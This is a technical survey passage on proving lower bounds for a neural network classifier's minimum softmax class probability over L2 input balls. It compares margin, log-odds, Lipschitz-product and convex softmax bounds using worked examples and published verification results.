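# Bounding a neural network's lowest class probability over an L2 ball of inputs

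## The minimum class probability and the ways to bound it

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, and a small change in the input can change these probabilities a lot. The minimum class probability is the lowest probability that one chosen class can reach when the input moves by at most a given distance. It matters wherever people act on the probability as well as the label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) mention medical systems that keep confident diagnoses and pass unsure ones to a doctor, and lenders who price credit by estimated risk. If a clinic sets the cut-off for keeping a diagnosis at 0.9, it may want to know whether a little scanner noise could lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.6.

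The exact minimum is hard to compute for all but small networks, so researchers mostly look for provable lower bounds, ideally ones close to the minimum.

### Scores, probabilities and distances

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Write z_j for the logit of class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Exponentials are always positive, so no class ever gets a probability of exactly zero, a point on which Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, relies. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, accordingly work with an equivalent form that contains only differences between logits:

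p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic sigmoid, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t is the chosen class's logit minus the other class's. "Class probability" here always means the softmax output. Calibration, meaning whether classes given probability 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, is a separate question.

The hidden layers sit between the input and the logits. A typical hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of each logit in a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces that meet along folds, and these folds cause most of the difficulty in bounding the minimum class probability.

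The L2 norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L2 ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of x, so in the plane it is a disc. Much published work on verifying networks instead uses the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any entry, whose ball in the plane is a square. In n dimensions, the L∞ ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of the same radius, but its corners are at distance ε√n from x. A lower bound over the L∞ ball therefore also holds over the L2 ball, though it is usually loose, whereas a lower bound over the L2 ball may not hold over the L∞ ball.

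For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55. A common L2 radius for such pictures is 36/255, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size can move one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

### The optimisation problem

With the network, the input x, the class y and the radius ε all fixed, the minimum class probability is

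p_min = min p_y(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

The minimum is taken over inputs only. It exists because a standard network's class probability varies continuously with the input and the ball is closed and bounded. The chosen class y is usually the network's prediction at x, but it could also be the correct label or the class whose probability a doctor cares about.

Wei and colleagues note that most verification work stops at the logits, the scores before the softmax, and that few people have reasoned formally about the probabilities. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose verification as minimising the margin z_y − z_j over the ball for each rival class j. If every minimum is positive, class y keeps the highest logit throughout the ball. Methods for bounding these margins carry over well to probabilities, since the network and the ball are the same. But the probability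 depends on all the rivals at once, and the input that is worst for one margin need not be worst for another.

The ball may also contain impossible inputs, such as an image with a pixel darker than black. Excluding them cannot lower the minimum, so a lower bound over the full ball also holds for the possible inputs.

### Upper bounds by trial, lower bounds by proof

The class probability at any input in the ball is an upper bound on the minimum. If the lowest value among a thousand inputs is 0.62, the minimum is at most 0.62, but it could be 0.61 or 0.05. Adversarial attacks, which use the network's gradients to search for inputs with a low class probability, generally find much lower values than random trials do, but they also give only upper bounds. The ball contains infinitely many inputs, so failing to find a lower value doesn't prove that none exists.

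A guarantee needs a sound lower bound, meaning a number proved to be no higher than the true minimum. If an input in the ball gives a probability of 0.62 and someone proves a lower bound of 0.55, the minimum lies between the two, which is close enough for many purposes. Li and colleagues describe attacks as approaching a value from above and verification as approaching the same value from below.

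A useful lower bound must be tight, meaning close to the true minimum, as well as sound. Zero is a sound lower bound on every class probability of every network, but it is useless. A low bound is hard to interpret without knowing how tight it is. If the bound is 0.1, some input in the ball may bring the probability down to 0.1, or the method may be crude and the true minimum 0.8. An attack that finds an input in the ball with a probability of 0.12 resolves the ambiguity, because the true minimum must then lie between 0.1 and 0.12.

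Proofs that a bound is sound normally treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round, and they may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a bound that is correct for the mathematical network can be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

### Exact methods and cheaper ones

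An exact method returns the true minimum, up to a stated tolerance, given enough time. The literature also uses the word "complete", mostly for verifiers, which are programs that decide a yes-or-no property. In the definitions of Szász and colleagues, a verifier may return true, false or unknown. It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a complete verifier as one that produces a violating input whenever the property fails. One can also use a yes-or-no verifier to estimate the minimum by bisection. One checks whether p_y stays above 0.5 throughout the ball, then above 0.75 if it does or 0.25 if it does not, and keeps halving the interval.

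Exact verification can take too long, since the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition, on 10,000 test properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 hit the time limit, and the share ranged from 1.3% for the easiest network to 14.3% for the hardest. So exact verification now succeeds on most inputs for networks of this kind. But the tests used L∞ balls and checked only whether the label could change, and ordinary networks are harder to verify than ones trained to be certifiable.

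The competition's scoring also shows how seriously the field takes soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Faster methods avoid the hard search by minimising over a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. The result is a sound lower bound because it cannot exceed the true minimum, but it can be much lower. The fastest version, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), uses interval arithmetic to carry an interval for each unit through the layers. Linear and semidefinite relaxations use better-fitting sets but take longer. Li and colleagues regard this trade-off between scale and tightness as the main obstacle in the field. Another approach is to change the classifier so that a quickly computed bound becomes tight, either by training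 it for that purpose or by randomised smoothing, which averages its outputs over random noise and gives guarantees that hold with a stated high probability.

### Lipschitz constants

One family of cheap bounds needs only a single number. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L‖u − v‖₂ for all inputs u and v

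The function f(t) = 3t has Lipschitz constant 3, the ReLU has 1, and the sigmoid has 1/4. For a differentiable function with a single output, the smallest valid L is the greatest length its gradient reaches anywhere (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). If a single-output function f has constant L, then f(x) − Lε is a lower bound on f everywhere in the ball of radius ε around x.

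A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one need only hold inside the given ball. The local constant can be much smaller, because the steepest part of a network may lie far from x. Nair uses "local" for the steepness at a single point, which does not bound the steepness elsewhere in a ball. For example, the ReLU has slope 0 at t = −1, but its output rises from 0 there to 1 at t = 1. Below, a local constant always covers the entire ball.

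### Keeping the label and keeping the probability

A certified radius is a distance within which the predicted class provably does not change. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong nearby. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

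*LipNeXt* (2026) lists certified robust accuracies for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The largest version of a 2023 network design by Araujo and colleagues classifies 73.3% of the test photographs correctly. Its certified robust accuracy is 64.8% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 55.7% at 72/255 and 47.1% at 108/255. The newer networks that *LipNeXt* introduces do better on nearly every measure. The certified accuracies are lower bounds, since a photograph without a certificate may still be safe. *LiST* (2026) puts the true robust accuracy between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

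A test of margins checks whether a class keeps the highest logit, not how low its probability can go. Among ten classes, a class with probability 0.3 still ranks first if the other nine share the remaining 0.7 equally, at about 0.078 each. Its logit is then 1.35 higher than each of the others, so it passes the test, even though the network could have given it a probability of 0.99 at the original input.

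A lower bound on a class's probability guarantees the label only if the bound is high enough. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* for class scores averaged over noise. With more than two classes, a probability below 1/2 may not determine the label. For example, a class with probability 0.3 ranks first if nine other classes have about 0.078 each, but not if another class has 0.4. A class is certain not to rank first only when its probability is below one divided by the number of classes. With two classes, both thresholds are 1/2, so the label changes exactly when the probability crosses 1/2.

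Kumar and colleagues also describe how much the two guarantees can differ. Suppose a two-class network assigns the same label to 95% of the noisy copies of an input. Counting votes then yields a large certified radius, even if the network gave that label a probability of only 0.51 on each of those copies.

Attackers can change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used tiny perturbations to make image classifiers more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, with no loss of accuracy. Emde and colleagues measured the effect of such an attack on calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their attack raised it from 3.70% to 47.23% for a standard ImageNet classifier without changing any predicted label, so monitoring accuracy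 would not have detected the attack. They therefore ask for two certificates, one that the label stays fixed and one that the confidence stays within limits.

Their "confidence" is the highest probability that the network gives to any class, which equals the probability of the chosen class only while that class ranks highest. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.1, but the probability of a particular class can be as close to zero as the logits allow.

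### A small network for comparing the methods

The test case for every method in the following sections is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The input is x = (1.2, 1.6) and the weight vector is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The hidden units compute ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x). The logit of class A is the sum of their outputs, and the logit of class B is always 0.

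At the given input, w·x = 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. The first hidden unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so the logits are 2 for A and 0 for B. For any input at all, at most one of the two units is active and their sum equals the absolute value of w·x. The class probability of A is therefore

p_A = sigmoid(|w·x|), which at x is sigmoid(2) = 0.881

The task is to bound p_A from below over the L2 balls of radius 1 and radius 3 around x. The network has a single fold, the line where w·x = 0, which is at distance 2 from x. The ball of radius 1 lies entirely on one side of this line, where the logit of A is a linear function of the input, but the ball of radius 3 crosses it.

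## Turning a probability bound into a bound on logit differences

Because the softmax is a fixed formula, a few lines of algebra turn a limit on how far the logits can move into a lower bound on the probability. There are several ways to do the algebra, and a poor choice can make the probability bound much looser than the logit limit allows.

If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most Lε between the center of the ball and any other point in it. One can then bound each margin separately, the log-odds of the chosen class, or the probability directly.

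### One margin at a time

Write m_j = z_y − z_j for the margin over rival j. The worst movement of length Lε lowers z_y by Lε/√2 and raises z_j by the same amount, because |a| + |b| is never more than √2 times √(a² + b²). Everywhere in the ball, therefore,

m_j(x′) ≥ m_j(x) − √2 Lε

The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L limits the change in the whole logit vector, so the two logits cannot both move by Lε. Some real perturbations come close to the worst direction. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that the largest ratio of margin change to logit change for perturbed images was 1.414.

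The probability rises with every margin, so the lower bounds on the margins can go straight into the softmax:

p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j(x) + √2 Lε))

If a margin has a Lipschitz constant smaller than √2 L, that constant can replace √2 L in the margin's term. For networks that end in a linear layer, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, get such a constant by multiplying the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers by ‖w_y − w_j‖₂, where w_y and w_j are the last layer's weight rows for classes y and j.

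In the small example network, the logit for A is |w·x|, which changes by no more than the distance the input moves, and the logit for B is constant, so L = 1. The formula with √2 L allows for B's logit rising while A's falls, and at radius 1 it gives a lower bound of sigmoid(2 − √2) = 0.642. The margin itself has Lipschitz constant 1, which gives sigmoid(2 − 1) = 0.731, the true minimum.

### The log-odds

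The log-odds of class y combine all the rivals in a single number:

h = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j), with p_y = sigmoid(h)

The derivative of h is 1 with respect to z_y and −q_j with respect to z_j, where q_j is rival j's share of the probability that the rivals have between them. The gradient's length is therefore √(1 + Σ q_j²). The shares add up to 1, so the length is at most √2, and

p_y ≥ sigmoid(h(x) − √2 Lε)

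Since exp(−h) = Σ exp(−m_j), the common factor exp(√2 Lε) comes out of the sum, and this expression equals the margin formula. A program can therefore compute either one when all the margins share a single constant.

The length of h's gradient approaches its upper limit, √2, when one rival has nearly all of the remaining probability. If nine rivals share that probability equally, the length is √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.054, so √2 overstates the steepness there by about a third.

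The two formulas give different bounds when the margins have different constants. Suppose that a class leads one rival by 2, with constant 1, and another by 8, with constant 3. At ε = 1, bounding each margin separately gives 1/(1 + exp(−1) + exp(−5)) = 0.727. Using the larger constant for the log-odds gives only 0.268, because it applies the more distant rival's constant to both margins.

Separate margins do worse when the rivals cannot all be at their worst together. Let the margins be 2 − u and 2 + u, where the input moves u anywhere between −1 and 1 and the original input has u = 0. Each margin can fall to 1, so the separate bounds give

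1/(1 + 2 exp(−1)) = 0.576

But when one margin is 1, the other is 3, so the true minimum is 1/(1 + exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.705. The log-odds are h = 2 − log(2 cosh u), with slope −tanh u, so their local Lipschitz constant inside this range is tanh(1) = 0.762. The resulting bound is sigmoid(1.307 − 0.762) = 0.633, which recovers nearly half of the loss.

The improvement comes from cancellation between the margins' gradients. The gradient of h is their average, weighted by the shares q_j, and at u = 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite. Bounding each margin first misses this cancellation because it discards the gradients' directions. The remaining gap, from 0.633 to 0.705, arises because h falls at its steepest rate only at the ends of the range, while the bound uses that rate throughout.

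### The probability itself

One could instead bound how fast the softmax output changes, without using logit differences. The softmax's matrix of derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of class probabilities. Luo and colleagues bound this matrix using variance. For any unit vector v, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v equals the variance of the entry v_i when one draws i with probability p_i. The largest and smallest entries of v differ by at most √2, and a quantity confined to an interval of width r has variance at most r²/4. The L2 Lipschitz constant of the softmax is therefore at most 1/2.

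Many papers have bounded the softmax's steepness by 1 instead of 1/2, and one claimed 1/4. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) also gives the upper bound of 1/2, and Nair proved that no smaller constant works, in the L2 norm or any other ℓp norm. The steepness approaches 1/2 when two classes each have almost half the probability. With more than two classes, it never reaches 1/2 in the L2 norm, because the other classes always have some probability. Nair also perturbed the inputs of softmaxes inside trained models and compared the change in output with the change in input. The largest ratio was 0.4999 for attention scores in the language model GPT-2, while the ratios for the class logits of ResNet-50, an image classifier, stayed well below 1/2.

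The constant 1/2 limits the movement of the whole probability vector. A single probability moves more slowly. Its gradient has length p_y √((1 − p_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} p_j²), which is at most √2 p_y(1 − p_y) and hence at most √2/4, or 0.354. The resulting bound is

p_y(x′) ≥ p_y(x) − (√2/4) Lε

The log-odds bound is always higher than the direct bound when L and the radius ε are positive. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so lowering h by √2 Lε lowers the probability by at most (√2/4) Lε, and the direct bound always subtracts this maximum. The two bounds are close only when the probability crosses the steep middle of the sigmoid. For example, with a starting probability of 0.670 and L = ε = 1, the log-odds bound is 0.330 and the direct bound is 0.316.

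For a confident prediction the difference is large. With p_y = 0.99 and L = ε = 1, the log-odds start at 4.595 and give sigmoid(4.595 − 1.414) = 0.960. The direct bound gives 0.636 with the one-coordinate constant and 0.49 with the softmax's 1/2, which is too low even to guarantee the label. The same L supports all three numbers. The results for the small network, again with L = 1, follow the same order:

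| Method | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax constant 1/2 | 0.381 | below 0 |
| One-coordinate constant √2/4 | 0.527 | below 0 |
| Log-odds with √2 L | 0.642 | 0.096 |
| Margin with its own constant 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| True minimum | 0.731 | 0.500 |

At radius 3, even the margin's own Lipschitz constant gives a loose bound. The logit of A falls to 0 at the fold and then rises again, but the constant only limits the rate of change, so the bound has to allow for a fall to −1.

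The comparison assumes that every method starts from the same L. A small Lipschitz constant for the probability itself could give a better bound, but it must be proved to hold over the ball. *CalCErt* (2026), a method for certifying the calibration of medical image classifiers, limits the change in confidence with a local Lipschitz constant that is only a first-order approximation, so its result is not a sound bound. In the small network, the slope of p_A at x is 0.105. Extrapolating from that slope gives a minimum of about 0.776 at radius 1, but the true minimum is 0.731 because the sigmoid gets steeper as the probability falls.

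### The certified radius

The margin bound also gives a certified radius. If M is the smallest margin at x, every margin stays positive as long as √2 Lε is less than M, so the radius is

M / (√2 L)

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this by tracking the chosen class's logit and the highest rival logit. The highest rival logit cannot change by more than the largest change in any single rival logit, so the proof holds even if a different rival becomes the highest. Brau and colleagues state the result for every ℓp norm. In the L∞ norm, each logit can change by the full amount at once, so the divisor becomes 2L.

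*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that the formula is tight if one knows only the network's Lipschitz constant. If a network's top two logits move in opposite directions at equal speed while the others stay fixed, its margin shrinks at exactly the rate √2 L.

Trained networks usually keep their label over a larger radius than even an accurate local Lipschitz constant would certify. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants from the largest gradients they could find, then compared the radii those constants would give with the smallest label-changing perturbations that an attack found. The perturbations were about 1.8 times as large as the radii for an ordinarily trained network and more than 2.4 times as large for one trained on attacked inputs. For a network trained to have a large certified radius, the ratio was 1.15.

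In the small network the margin is 2. The certified radius is 1.414 using √2 L and 2 using the margin's own Lipschitz constant. The fold is also at distance 2, but B never exceeds A, even on the fold, where the two tie.

With K classes, the log-odds bound at the edge of the certified radius may be as low as 1/K. To keep the probability at or above a chosen level τ, one solves the log-odds bound for the distance instead:

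ε = (h(x) − log(τ/(1 − τ))) / (√2 L)

A probability of 0.99 with L = 1 stays above 0.5 up to a distance of 3.25, but above 0.9 only up to 1.70.

### When the softmax cannot be removed

The log-odds h can replace the probability p_y because h increases with p_y, so the same input minimizes both. This replacement is not available for two common designs.

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several separately trained networks, so the average depends on every network's log-odds rather than on a single set. Bounding each network separately and averaging the bounds is sound, but the result can be very loose. Suppose two networks have log-odds 2u and −2u for a class, with u between −1 and 1. Their average probability is always 0.5, but each network's probability can fall to 0.119, so the average of the separate bounds is 0.119.

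The other design is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention layers score how relevant each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) is to another, apply a softmax to the scores, and use the results as weights in an average of vectors computed from the tokens. A larger weight may raise or lower a class probability, depending on the later layers, so a verifier needs both upper and lower bounds on the softmax. The bounds must be functions of the scores so that the verifier can relate them to the input.

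Wei and colleagues derived such bounds. Let d_j = z_j − z_y, the negative of the margin, and suppose that d_j lies between a_j and b_j throughout the ball. The simplest bounds are constants:

P_lo = 1/(1 + Σ exp(b_j)) and P_hi = 1/(1 + Σ exp(a_j)), with sums over the rivals

P_lo, the bound from separate margins, is sound, but it is a fixed number that no longer depends on the input. An optimiser therefore cannot use the fact that five networks in an ensemble all receive the same picture. It needs a lower bound that is convex (curving upwards) and an upper bound that is concave (curving downwards). These bounds keep the problem convex, so solvers can find its global optimum.

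The exponential-reciprocal bounds start from p_y = 1/S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(d_j). An exponential curves upwards, so between a_j and b_j it lies below its chord, the straight line joining its endpoints:

exp(d_j) ≤ C_j(d_j) = [(b_j − d_j) exp(a_j) + (d_j − a_j) exp(b_j)] / (b_j − a_j)

Replacing every exponential by its chord makes S larger and the probability smaller, which gives the lower bound. The reciprocal 1/S also curves upwards, and its own chord gives the upper bound:

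1/(1 + Σ C_j(d_j)) ≤ p_y ≤ P_hi + P_lo − P_hi P_lo S

Earlier transformer verifiers replaced each curve with a straight line. The new bounds keep the curve wherever it is already convex (for a lower bound) or concave (for an upper bound), so they are never looser than the linear bounds.

The log-sum-exp bounds start from log p_y = −log S. For the upper bound, Wei and colleagues draw the chord of the exponential function between log P_lo and log P_hi and evaluate it at −log S:

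p_y ≤ [P_hi (−log S − log P_lo) + P_lo (log P_hi + log S)] / (log P_hi − log P_lo)

For the lower bound with two classes, they draw a chord under the concave function −log S and then take the exponential. Writing w = (d − a)/(b − a) for the position of d in its interval, the result is

p_y ≥ P_lo^w · P_hi^(1−w)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the constant bounds. The exponential-reciprocal lower bound is the weighted harmonic mean of the same two numbers, and a harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric one. So with two classes the log-sum-exp bound is always at least as tight. (The last line of the published proof has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is stated correctly.) The values for two classes at d = 0, when d can range from −2 to 2, show the size of the differences:

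| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| True probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one here, despite being more complicated.

With more than two classes, the log-sum-exp upper bound is still at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one, but neither lower bound is always tighter. The log-sum-exp method then has two versions. One divides exp(z_y) by a sum of chords drawn on the raw logits. The other, which Wei and colleagues mark with a star, first subtracts the logit with the highest midpoint from all the others. In tests on synthetic probabilities, the plain version was better when the leading class's average probability was below about 0.8, and the starred version was better when it was above about 0.9.

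However, when the chosen class is also the leading class, the starred version is identical to the exponential-reciprocal bound. This is usually the case when someone wants to know how low the probability of a confident prediction can fall. The new method gains little in this case, but for classes with low probabilities it reduced the average gap by a factor of 2.5 or more.

### Experiments with ensembles

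Wei and colleagues tested the bounds on an ensemble of five small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units and about 94.5% accuracy. For the first 100 test images, they bounded the worst negative log-likelihood (−log of the probability of the correct digit) over L∞ balls, using linear relaxations of the ReLUs and solving one convex problem per image. They also ran an attack, and the negative log-likelihood it reached limits how much tighter any bound could be.

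Applying exp(−score) to their averages turns them into geometric means of the correct digit's probability, which was 0.900 without perturbation:

| L∞ radius | Linear bound | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp (starred) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/256 | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.817 |
| 3/256 | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.752 |
| 4/256 | 0.484 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.666 |

The better softmax bounds help, but not much. At radius 4/256, the score was 0.726 with the linear bounds, 0.690 with the best new ones and 0.407 under attack, so the new bounds closed about a ninth of the gap. The remaining gap must come from the relaxed ReLUs, looseness still in the softmax bounds, or the attack falling short of the strongest possible one. The new bounds took about 92 seconds per image on one processor, compared with 10.9 for the linear ones, though the solver was general-purpose.

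Treating the five networks separately roughly halved the time, to about 42 seconds, and raised the score at 4/256 only from 0.690 to 0.712. Separate treatment can cause the loss shown in the two-network example above, but these networks apparently tend to fail on similar inputs, which keeps the loss small.

The networks in a second MNIST ensemble each had three hidden layers of 100 units and were trained on attacked images. Even at 6/256, the ensemble's score bound was 0.0585, which corresponds to a probability of 0.943, and the lowest probability the attack found was 0.968. Changing the networks made far more difference than changing the softmax bound. On CIFAR-10 at 4/256, the exponential-reciprocal bound gave a slightly better score than the log-sum-exp bound, 2.940 compared with 3.013. Those networks had accuracies of only 28% to 43%, so the result is weak evidence about useful models.

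### Experiments with attention layers

For attention, Wei and colleagues used tangent planes to the curved bounds, taken at the midpoint of the score ranges, in bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from layer to layer. Here the choice of softmax bound mattered much more. They tested three MNIST networks on 500 images each. For the largest network at L∞ radius 5/256, the share of labels they could certify rose from 13.0% with the earlier linear bounds to 41.2% with the starred log-sum-exp bounds. For the middle one at 6/256, it rose from 11.0% to 46.0%.

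They suggest that the earlier method accumulates error because it replaces the curve with a linear approximation at every step, while theirs does so only once, at the end. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gains were at most about two percentage points.

All these experiments used L∞ balls. The softmax formulas also work for L2 balls, because they need only intervals for the logits or scores, but the measured numbers do not apply to L2 balls. A bound proved over an L∞ ball of radius 4/256 covers L2 balls only up to that radius, about 0.016.

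*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves a common subproblem in attention without curves or chords. Given a separate interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each softmax output, it finds the exact minimum of the weighted sum. With the other scores fixed, the sum only rises or only falls as one score increases, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. In one such minimum, the scores with the smallest coefficients are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends. After sorting the coefficients, a program has to try only K + 1 dividing points for K scores, instead of 2^K combinations.

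In synthetic tests with 128 scores, this took 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for the log-sum-exp bounds, and reduced the average gap between the bound and the attack result from 0.677 to 0.543. On small image transformers that distinguished the digits 0 and 1, it raised the share of images certified at L∞ radius 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

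Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only separate score intervals and fixed coefficients. But separate score intervals, like separate margin bounds, lose information about which values occur together, so they include combinations of scores that no single input produces. The exact minimum of a single class probability over separate logit intervals occurs when z_y is at its lower end and every rival logit is at its upper end. Direct bounds on the margins can be tighter because they may account for the tendency of z_y and z_j to rise and fall together.

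Besides the softmax, attention bounds are also loose because the scores are products of quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address these products in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Over any rectangle of values, the surface q·k has two different planes below it and two above, and neither plane in a pair is closer to the surface everywhere. An earlier verifier always used the same plane from each pair. Liu and colleagues combine both planes in each pair with a ReLU, which lets them reuse established methods for relaxing ReLUs. Their results were tighter on most of 1,400 tasks across ten text classifiers, though verification took longer.

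Attention also complicates the search for a Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the local bound of Yudin and colleagues for a single attention head as

‖W_V‖₂ (‖P‖₂ + 2‖x‖₂² ‖A‖₂ max_i ‖diag(P_i) − P_i P_iᵀ‖₂)

W_V is the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged, A is the matrix that turns pairs of tokens into scores, and P_i is the i-th row of the attention weights P. The last factor is the steepness of the softmax, which is at most 1/2 and is close to 0 when nearly all the attention goes to one token. But the formula also includes the squared size of the input, so it gives no finite constant that holds for all inputs. A bound over a ball has to cover the attention weights at every input in the ball.

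## Bounding with one Lipschitz constant for the whole network

The formulas above require a Lipschitz constant L, which must be computed from the trained weights. A global constant has to be computed only once per network. After that, finding a lower bound on a class probability for any input and radius takes one forward pass and a short calculation. But most methods return a constant well above even the network's maximum steepness over all inputs.

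### Multiplying the layers' constants

If one function has Lipschitz constant L₁ and another has L₂, applying one after the other gives a function with constant at most L₁L₂. A layer that computes Wx + b has a constant equal to the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖₂, which is the largest singular value of the matrix. The added constants b cancel when one subtracts two outputs, and the ReLU has constant 1. A network with weight matrices W_1 to W_K therefore satisfies

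L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ × … × ‖W_2‖₂ × ‖W_1‖₂

In the small example network, the rows of the first matrix are w and −w, so its spectral norm is √2. The last matrix has the row (1, 1) for class A and (0, 0) for class B, so its norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, while the true constant is 1. Multiplying the product by √2 to convert the logit constant into a margin constant gives 2.83. The lower bound on the probability of A at radius 1 is therefore sigmoid(2 − 2.83) = 0.304, compared with a true minimum of 0.731.

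Programs usually compute a spectral norm with the power method. They multiply a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ, rescale it to length 1, and repeat until it points in the direction that W stretches most. (The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is slightly too small.)

A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over a picture, is also linear, but its matrix can be very large. If the layer turns 64 channels of 32 by 32 values into 64 channels of the same size, the matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, avoid writing it out. For a linear layer f with matrix M, the power method needs the vector MᵀMx, which is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², and standard software computes gradients automatically. Their program AutoLip extends the product rule to any network built from operations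 with known Lipschitz constants.

Most common activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less, but Luo and colleagues calculate about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Twelve GELU layers would multiply the bound by about 4.3.

Pooling layers shrink a picture by summarising small windows of it, and their Lipschitz constant depends on the type of pooling and whether the windows overlap. Averaging over separate 2 by 2 windows has constant 1/2. Scaman and Virmaux list max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, with constant 1, but this holds only if the windows do not overlap. With 3 by 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can be the largest value in four windows, so the constant is 2. The image classifier AlexNet has three such layers, so counting each as 1 makes the product eight times smaller than the rule requires.

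A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch, x + φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the branch's constant. For fifty blocks with branch constants of 0.1, this rule gives a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The rule covers the worst case, in which the branch's output changes in the same direction as its input. If the branch computes −x/2, the block halves every distance, so its constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. Luo and colleagues prove a more general bound for networks with arbitrary skip connections. Their bound is the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the constants along each route. For a chain of residual blocks, this sum equals the block-by-block product.

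Dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, a result that Luo and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, a and −a, and the attention score between two tokens is their product. All the scores for the first token are 0, so its output is the average of the three. Raising the first token slightly shifts attention from −a towards a, and the output rises at the rate (1 + 2a²)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases. A finite constant for a standard transformer therefore requires a limit on the size of the inputs or a different form of attention.

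### Why the product is too large

The product would be exact if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer multiplies the second by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they multiply every distance by 10.

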